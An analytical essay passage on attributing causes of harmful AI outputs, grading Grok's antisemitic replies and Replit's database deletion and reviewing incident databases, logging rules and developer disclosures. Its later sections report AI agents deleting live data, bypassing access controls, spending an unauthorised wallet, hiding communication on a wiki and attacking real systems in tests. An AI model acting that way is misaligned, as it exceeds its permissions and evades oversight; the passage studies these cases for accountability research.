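Outsiders have far less evidence. The table grades two possible causes of Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025: the three lines that xAI blamed, taken together, and the separate instruction of 4 July about "politically incorrect" claims. It grades one possible cause of the Replit deletion, the database that development work shared with the live site. The Replit score excludes later attempts to recreate the incident.

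| Question | Grok: three added lines | Grok: 4 July instruction | Replit: shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | – |
| 3. Withdrawal | +1 | – | – |
| 4. Re-exposure | – | – | – |
| 5. Others alone | – | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Neutral edit | – | – | – |
| 7. Presence | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 8. Dose | – | – | – |
| 9. Similar sessions | +1 | +1 | – |
| 10. Log or public record | +1 | +1 | +1 |
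| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **2** |
| **Grade** | **Probable** | **Probable** | **Possible** |

A "probable" for the three added lines seems about right, but several of the answers are open to dispute.

Grok had had problems with its prompt before. In February 2025, users found an instruction in it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. Informed Comment (2025) reports that after Grok's "white genocide" replies in May, independent researchers got similar responses by putting an instruction to treat the claims as true before their prompts. This resembled a re-exposure test, except that the researchers used their own wording instead of xAI's. But neither episode involved praise for Hitler, so a strict assessor could answer no to question 1.

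It is unclear whether the worst replies began after the faulty update. xAI dates the update to the night of 7 July. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is dated 6 July. The entry covers political bias as well as antisemitism, so its date doesn't prove that the worst replies began before the update. If they did, the answer to question 2 would be no.

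The point for withdrawal is based on xAI's own ablations and its replay of the original threads. Grok's public recovery would be weaker evidence, partly because xAI also announced new content filters, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* reports.

Question 5 is the hardest to answer, because commentators proposed several other causes:

- Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, relays the common objection that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely.
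- PolitiFact reports that Musk had asked users in June for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and that many of the replies were false. It is unclear whether any of them reached the model that was answering on 8 July.
- Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that toxic output was unsurprising from models first trained on unfiltered online text, although he also thought that the changes to Grok had encouraged it.

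Nobody outside xAI has tested any of these alone, so the table has a dash. An assessor who believes xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model might answer no instead, which would bring the total to 9 and the grade to "definite". A sceptic who answers no to questions 1 and 2 and yes to question 5 would get a total of only 2, which is graded "possible". The same public record can therefore support any grade except "doubtful".

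A worse problem is that the 4 July instruction also counts as a probable cause, although nobody has published a test of whether it produced these replies. Earlier reports, timing, presence, similar sessions and a public record are worth 6 points in all. A candidate can earn all 6 without any experiment, lose 1 because another possible cause is known, and still be rated "probable".

For Replit, the shared database gets its first point because agents have made similar mistakes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues count 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount, including one in which Claude Code removed the live systems of a company called DataTalks.Club. Replit's agent also had credentials for the live database and a task that seemed to need a database change. It might have deleted the records even without a shared database, so the shared database gets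 −1 on question 5.

The rebuilt version could change the grade a great deal. An assessor who accepts its results as evidence about the original would give 1 point for withdrawal, 2 for re-exposure and 2 on question 5, for a total of 8. But five of those points would come from one experiment, and the 2 on question 5 are hardly justified, because a valid control has to make the harm impossible. If the assessor had used GPT-5.6-luna, which never wiped the database, the "no" on re-exposure would have lowered the total to 1.

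Even the 8 would apply only to the loss of the data, not to the agent's decision to run the command.

### Where the comparison with medicine holds

AI investigators have some advantages over drug assessors. A developer can make identical copies of the model, give the suspected cause to half of them and withhold it from the rest. This is also cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one replication at $3.28, from collecting the report to diagnosing the result on five models.

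Being able to rerun a scenario easily matters because a yes-or-no answer from a few runs is unreliable. In one rebuilt incident, an agent edited a wiki without approval in 1 of 3 sessions. When the researchers ran the same scenario 30 more times with the same model, it did so in 12 of them. At a harm rate of 40%, three runs show no harm about 22% of the time, and the assessor would then answer "no" to question 4 and deduct a point.

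But a drawback of identical copies is that replaying one conversation a thousand times is like observing one patient a thousand times, whereas knowledge about a drug comes from many different people.

The bigger difference is that a patient can stop taking the drug, but a chatbot always needs some weights, prompt and settings. An investigator can only replace these, so the result of a withdrawal test holds only for the chosen replacement.

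### Why pretraining can never be "definite"

For pretraining, even substitution is out of reach for almost everyone. The pharmacy can't retrain the model without some of its documents (withdrawal), train it again with them (re-exposure), remove an equal number of unrelated documents (the neutral edit) or vary how many it removes (dose). All four questions get "do not know". The maximum on the full scale is 13, so the highest possible score is

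$$13 - (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 8$$

A "definite" grade requires 9 points. Pretraining can score at most 8, so it can't be graded a definite cause, however strong the rest of the evidence is. Even a score of 8 requires that the harm began when a newly pretrained model came into use. If the pretraining had not changed, question 2 would deduct one point instead of adding two, and the maximum would be 5.

The ceiling on the score is a practical one. Tice and colleagues withdrew pretraining text from small models, at great expense, and a large developer could in principle do the same and earn the missing points.

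The ceiling biases comparisons between candidate causes. When a patient takes several drugs, the usual rule is to treat the one with the highest score as the cause. Suppose something learned in pretraining makes the pharmacy's chatbot wrongly approve the painkillers in 50% of runs, and a new line in the system prompt raises the rate to 60%. With enough runs, the pharmacy can show that the rate falls when the line is removed, rises again when it is restored, rises further when it appears twice and barely changes after a neutral edit. The line scores 10 even after losing a point on question 5, which makes it a "definite" cause, while pretraining can score at most 8.

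But by the 1 − 1/RR formula, the line may be responsible for as few as one in six of the wrong approvals. Using the scale would shift blame towards whatever is easiest to edit, usually the pharmacy's prompt rather than the developer's training. Companies already have an incentive to describe failures this way, and a table of points would make the description look more rigorous than it is.

### Flowcharts, evidence grades and effect sizes

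A flowchart can at least stop an assessor from confusing a candidate that passed a test with one that nobody tested. A version for AI outputs might have four steps:

1. Was the candidate part of the recorded configuration? If nobody can tell, the case is "unassessable". If it was absent, the candidate is "unlikely".
2. Has anyone run a withdrawal test? If not, the candidate is "untested".
3. Did the harm rate fall? If not, or if a neutral edit lowered it just as much, the candidate is "unlikely".
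4. Did the harm return on re-exposure? If so, and if someone has also tried a neutral edit, the candidate is "definite". If either test is missing, it is "probable". If the harm did not return, it is only "possible".

Measured effects are another option. The table below gives each effect as τ, the recorded harm rate minus the rate without the candidate cause, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

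| Candidate in the pharmacy incident | Points | Flowchart | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | Definite | Definite | 48 (36 to 60) |
| Misleading leaflet | Probable | Definite | 25 (12 to 38) |
| Leading question | Possible | Unlikely | 8 (−6 to 22) |
| Temperature of 1, compared with 0.5 | Possible | Unlikely | −9 (−22 to 4) |
| Fine-tuning, compared with the previous version | Doubtful | Unlikely | 3 (−11 to 17) |
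| Pretraining | Doubtful | Untested | Not measured |

The flowchart handles pretraining accurately. It also improves the rating of Grok's 4 July instruction, which becomes "untested", while the three added lines stay "probable". But it rates both the line and the leaflet "definite", without showing that one had about twice the effect of the other.

Flowcharts are also harder to design than they look. The Liverpool team's second version produced a kappa of only 0.27 on ten children's cases and 0.13 on ten adult cases. Gallagher and colleagues add that a small group designing such a tool by consensus risks "group-think". The four steps above have not been tested.

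The effect sizes contain more information than either set of grades. They show, for example, that "unlikely" is too strong for the leading question, because 100 runs can't rule out an effect of 22 points. If 1,000 runs of each version gave the same rates, the interval would be 4 to 12 points, and the question's wording would be a small but real cause.

Wang and colleagues take this approach when they judge a rebuilt incident. They compare the counts of harmful sessions with and without the hazard, using Fisher's exact test and correcting for the number of incidents they tested.

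Effect sizes have limits too. When causes act jointly, their separate effects don't sum to the harm rate. Here the line, the leaflet and the leading question total 81 percentage points, but the harm rate is 60%. Measuring effect sizes also requires running the system, which rules them out for most reported incidents.

For those incidents, a separate grade for the evidence would help. The investigator would give it alongside the verdict:

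- **A:** replays of the recorded configuration, with a neutral edit and published harm rates
- **B:** replays by the developer, without published harm rates
- **C:** a rebuilt version that uses other models or fills gaps with guesses
- **D:** statements and news reports only

The three added lines in Grok's prompt would then be "probable, B" and the 4 July instruction "probable, D", whereas the two candidates received the same grade from their points alone. Wang and colleagues rank sources differently when they choose which incidents to rebuild, putting a company's own postmortem first, then its confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and finally news reports. This order makes sense for establishing what happened but is less suitable for establishing why, because the company may prefer one cause to another.

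Missing answers also shouldn't be scored as zero. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for assigning responsibility among AI agents, robots and people who work together. If part of the record is missing, the system calculates the grade for every way of filling the gap that is consistent with the surviving records, then reports the lowest and highest results. The same method works for the points on the causality scale. In the pharmacy incident, pretraining has a total of 0 and five unknown answers, which could bring the total anywhere from −2 to 6. That range describes what the pharmacy knows much better than "doubtful" does.

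The rest of their method is harder to reuse. They cryptographically sign every message between agents, then remove a suspected command and rerun the events to check whether the bad outcome becomes less likely. Outsiders can't exactly replay a company's hosted model, so the checks become statistical. The grades also apply to message senders, so they can't cover pretraining or temperature.

Du and Chen's way of testing the system is more widely useful. They built cases based on public robot accidents, assigned responsibility in each one in advance, and report that their system recovered those assignments exactly. Language models acting as judges held somebody responsible even when the event was a genuine accident.

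A scale for chatbots could be tested against known causes, which drug scales have never had. Researchers could put a bad line, a bad leaflet or a bad batch of fine-tuning data into a working system, then give the records to several assessors without revealing which one they had chosen. The assessors would need written rules for every answer, and they would have to score the cases independently so that the researchers could measure agreement as well as accuracy. The four people who graded drug reports for Heckmann and colleagues had such rules and recorded a reason for each score, but they settled their disagreements by discussion, so their final scores don't show how much they first disagreed. Pretraining would again be the expensive part to test, because each planted cause would require training a new model.

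## Whether incident databases can support such judgments

Most people who want to explain a harmful output have no access to the system that produced it, so they start with public reports. Databases that collect these reports are much better at recording what went wrong than why it happened. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near misses from AI of every kind. AIAAIC is an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, and the OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage.

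### What an entry contains

In September 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, not official counts, so the implied average of between four and five reports per incident is only an estimate. Most of the reports are news stories, and some are official documents.

Five of the incidents on that page show how mixed the collection is. In two, police officers used licence-plate readers to track women. In a third, a man allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, and in a fourth, an attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. In the fifth, an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments, reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record.

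Only the scribe's error clearly raises the question of why a system produced a false output. The software may have transcribed a word incorrectly, the language model may have invented the claim, or a template may have required it to fill in a section on drug use. An investigator would need the recording, the transcript and the model's instructions to tell these apart, and reporters have little reason to include them in a news story. Titles in the database often contain "reportedly" or "allegedly", but these words express uncertainty about whether the event happened rather than about its cause.

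Ezell and colleagues explain that the database classifies incidents by features such as sector, type of harm and whether the problem arose in development or deployment, which is enough to see broad trends. But the entries lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Ezell and colleagues find the same weakness in AIAAIC and the OECD monitor.

Some entries state a cause. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports from several developers that the model had deleted their data. It classifies the event as an incident because the harm was "a direct consequence of the AI system's malfunction and misalignment". This attribution is based on a news article rather than a test.

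The OECD's definitions require the monitor to make some causal judgment. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard is an event in which it could lead to harm but hasn't. Sorting events this way means deciding whether the AI caused the harm, which is a different question from what caused the AI's output. The entry could correctly report that the model deleted the files but wrongly attribute this to misalignment, since a misleading file path or a badly worded request could have had the same result.

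### Known and potential causes

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to extract more information from such entries with a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures. For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure caused the harm, and marks each answer as known or only potential. The goal is nearly always known and the technology often is, but outsiders seldom know the cause of the failure, so experts have to infer it.

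The AI Incident Database uses this method. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the recorded cause was "distributional bias". That label is plausible but covers several of the candidate causes. The bias could have come from the pretraining text or from fine-tuning, for instance if the developer gave poor instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers.

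Marking causes as known or potential is a cruder way to grade causality, but it can separate causes that the ten-question scale adapted from Naranjo grades the same. The scale rated both the three lines added to Grok's prompt and the separate instruction of 4 July as "probable". An annotator could mark the added lines as known and the instruction as potential, which fits the evidence better.

However, annotators could mark a cause "known" either because a company announced it or because outsiders confirmed it by experiment. If somebody has tested a cause and found it unlikely, annotators can leave it out, but they have no lower grade to record that result.

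Broad categories can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and others in which a self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one after unexpected braking and one after misreading a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

### An audit of 253 reports

Wang and colleagues had to check public reports of agent incidents before rebuilding any of them. AI agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, and a person decided cases where no agent could confirm the source.

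| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

The corrections were usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. An error in any of these can ruin an attribution. An investigator with the wrong date may connect the harm to the wrong update, and one with the wrong model name will run the replay on the wrong weights.

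One of the two contradicted records came from a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Outright fabrication therefore seems rare, at least among reports that met the researchers' criteria. But "confirmed" means only that the record matches its best source, so a record that repeats an incorrect cause from a company's postmortem will still pass the audit.

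The gaps in most reports, which Wang and colleagues had to fill with neutral defaults, are a bigger obstacle than the errors.

| Missing detail | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Replay the output with the right weights |
| System prompt | Remove a suspect instruction and put it back |
| Earlier conversation | Test the user's wording or an earlier turn |
| Tool output before the harmful step | Test what the agent had just read |

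Without these, an assessor must answer "do not know" to most of the questions that depend on experiments. Small omissions can matter too. Of the 51 rebuilt incidents that did not repeat at first, 11 needed a detail of the original product that the report had left out. In four of these, the product automatically displayed images in the agent's replies, which let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything. When the researchers restored the missing details, 8 of the 11 repeated.

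### Agreement about causes that nobody tested

Wang and colleagues also labelled each incident's root cause, with categories such as "wrong target" and "untrusted instruction". Two language models from different companies did the labelling separately, each working from a summary of the report. Across the labelled features, agreement between the models (kappa) ranged from 0.65, on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm, to 0.88, on whether there was an attacker. The models disagreed on at least one feature in 134 incidents, and a third model resolved these disagreements.

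In a further check, one of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause in all of them. The third model then relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and gave the same root cause for 55 (a kappa of 0.70). This second check was not fully independent, because the same model had settled the earlier disagreements.

These figures are higher than most of those for people grading drug reactions, but the labelling task is easier. The labellers only had to choose the category that best fitted a written account, without judging whether something else was responsible. If a news story reports that an agent deleted a database because it misunderstood an instruction, ten careful readers will probably choose the same label, even if the instruction was clear and the real cause was a shared database that the story never mentions.

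Readers can agree more about the cause of an incident when they have less information. They might disagree over a full log because it supports three explanations, but have nothing to argue about in a one-sentence report that gives only one.

Among the rebuilt incidents, differences between root causes explained only 18% of the variance in harm rates, far less than differences between individual replications did. Two incidents with the same root-cause label often turned out very differently, so the label is a poor guide to whether an incident will happen again. It is still useful for finding similar cases.

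### Counting suspicions, as drug regulators do

Drug regulators have worked with poor reports for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times the 2011 total, according to Lopez and colleagues. Each report records someone's suspicion that a drug caused a reaction, and the agency does not treat it as a finding.

*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), whose writers include several agency staff, lists the weaknesses of these reports. Many reactions go unreported, and nobody knows exactly how many people take each drug, so the agency can't calculate how often a reaction occurs. There is no control group, and clinical details may be missing or wrong. Experts disagree about causes here too. In one of the agency's studies, three assessors graded reports on a five-point scale. Even when researchers reduced the grades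 to two groups ("possible" or higher, and "unlikely" or "unassessable"), all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

The agency therefore looks for patterns across reports as well as judging single ones. Experts assemble similar cases into a series and compare it with what they know about the drug. They also use disproportionality scores, which measure whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A common one is the proportional reporting ratio:

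$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

For an AI version, let *a* be the number of reports about one model that describe a particular harm, and *b* the number that describe other harms. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding numbers for all other models. Suppose 40 of 400 reports about model A describe deleted files, compared with 40 of 1,600 reports about other models. The ratio of these proportions is 0.1/0.025, or 4. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people use each model.

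A ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that model A deletes files four times as often. If programmers prefer model A, more of its users have files it could delete. A widely read story about one deletion may also prompt others to report theirs. A surge of complaints about flattery would lower the ratio by adding to *b*, even if model A went on deleting as many files as before.

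For most incidents, it makes more sense for AI incident databases to count suspected causes than to grade causes from a news story. Counting has worked informally, as users' complaints helped Anthropic isolate three serving faults in 2025. But databases built on news are badly suited to it, because finding a pattern requires every report, and journalists who cover the first case of an AI deleting a database won't cover the fiftieth.

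Counts also depend heavily on who publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. The catalogue also leaves out many cases of cheating that METR found less interesting, which is reasonable for a collection of examples but makes it unsuitable for counting.

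The same problem affects counts of causes. In Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, the most common root cause is untrusted instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page, at 41%. But 89 of the incidents are demonstrations by security researchers, who often test this kind of attack. Of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody outside a test, only 2 involved untrusted instructions.

An AI reporting system would therefore have to take reports directly from users and companies, separate demonstrations from real harm, and record the model's version and the date. It would also have to merge duplicates, which the AI Incident Database already does in part by grouping reports under one incident. Ball and colleagues found that the FDA's safety reviewers readily accepted software that finds duplicates but distrusted software that grades causality, partly because people find causality so hard to grade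 themselves. AI databases could sensibly start with finding duplicates too, and grade causality only in the few cases with logs.

### What developers would have to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what developers should put in an incident report from what they should store in case an investigator asks.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log | Every input and output of the model and the surrounding software, with times and session identifiers |
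| System | Exact version, temperature and random seed, links to public documents | Training methods, and a log of changes to data, feedback and scaffolding |
| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent did with each tool, what it received, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the same model version in the same environment. Ezell and colleagues suggest special interfaces or visits to the developer's offices, which would let outsiders run tests without taking the weights away.

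This list covers prompts, context and decoding settings well. It would help less with pretraining, since outsiders still couldn't retrain the model. Adding saved checkpoints from different training stages would help.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the pharmacy's logs would show what medicines its customers take and perhaps why. Redaction protects customers but can spoil a replay. In an experiment by Chatzi and colleagues, changing one character's name changed the ending of a story, so replacing a customer's name or illness might change the chatbot's answer. An investigator would need to work on the original logs in a secure setting and publish only the redacted version.

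How long developers store data also matters. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a rule violation. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage after an incident or when the stakes are high, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts. Some approved business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

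Keeping logs for thirty days can easily be too short. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In August, Anthropic found an incident from the previous January. These incidents happened in the companies' own training and testing, where the records had survived. If a customer's chatbot had produced the outputs under a 30-day limit, the logs would have been deleted by the time anyone looked.

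### What the rules require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

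That last rule protects the evidence a withdrawal test depends on. But reporting requires a causal link only between the whole system and the harm, so a provider can meet the condition without knowing which part of the system was responsible. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them. The Act also requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, a minimum that would have been slightly too short for Anthropic's January incident.

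Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Ezell and colleagues note that its third draft called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", and they object that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The final code of July 2025 is more specific about what a report should contain. It calls for the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. This is close to attribution in the sense used here, although a company could still meet the requirement with an untested explanation.

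California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, but they don't have to analyze the cause. The definition is narrow, so the pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer would probably not qualify.

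In September 2026 OpenAI's agents were found to have used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Even a mandatory report may add nothing to a public database, because it goes to a regulator.

### How far developers' explanations go

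After the wiki incident, OpenAI admitted that "it's past time for us to define standards" for sharing such cases, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had previously treated misalignment mostly as a research topic. Later in September it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and by 16 October there were 19 reports.

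These disclosures include the reasoning the model wrote down as it worked, which news reports almost never do. In one case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The task's automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect.

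Each of these points to a possible cause. The written reasoning appears to have led the model to make the payment, but models' accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. The grader's inconsistency suggests that training may sometimes have rewarded such behaviour. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has made a similar argument about the Hugging Face intrusion. Testing whether those rewards caused the behaviour would again require a comparable model trained without them.

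OpenAI's repairs won't reveal the cause either. The company strengthened security, cut off live internet access during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. If incidents become rarer, any of these changes could be the reason.

The technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion has the same limitation. OpenAI believes its agents began setting up unofficial message channels because it had trained them to work together through an official tool, and the habit spread. It reviewed the models' written reasoning from one training run and found that unauthorised communication remained about equally common throughout, while the more serious cases rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it also fits others, such as agents discovering by trial and error that sharing data earned rewards. Comparing these agents with a model trained without the official tool would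 distinguish between the explanations.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment goes furthest. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to think its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

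The researchers tested whether Claude Mythos 5 carried out the attack because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. They edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in the recorded transcript. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Belief in the simulation therefore seems a poor explanation for the attack. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

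The same configuration error exposed different weaknesses in different models, which a database entry reading "misconfigured test environment" would not show. The weights also mattered. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. Anthropic warns that such reruns cover only one step and place a model in the middle of another model's work, so they don't predict how Opus 5 would behave from the start.

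Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training. It found the same kind of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning runs, but the reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test. As with the stories that reduced blackmail, the success of a fix is weaker evidence about what caused the behavior.

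The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Outsiders can now check the company's interpretation of the events, though they still can't rerun the model's training.

### Fields a database could add

Anthropic's withdrawn explanation shows the risk of recording a cause as settled fact. An annotator who entered "model believed it was in a simulation" as the known cause in July would have had to change it in September. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion also changed within weeks. A database could allow for such changes with a few more fields, filled in separately for each candidate cause. The example is Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025.

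| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful output, separate from any later injury | Antisemitic posts on X |
| Candidate cause | Three instructions added by a software update |
| Reference configuration | The same model without those instructions |
| Who proposed the cause, when, and any later revision | xAI, July 2025 |
| Tests, with the number of runs | Removal tests and a replay; numbers not published |
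| Records that survive, and who holds them | The three lines are public; xAI has the test results |
| Grade for the cause and for the evidence | Probable, B |

The last field would need two options besides the usual grades. "Untested" would mean that someone could still run the test, as xAI could with the instruction of 4 July if it has kept the model and the posts. "Not assessable" would mean that nobody can, for example because the only record is a screenshot and the developer has deleted the log or retired the model. The annotator should also give the reason. If most cases were not assessable because logs had expired, regulators could require longer storage, but if companies were withholding the logs, investigators would need access to them.
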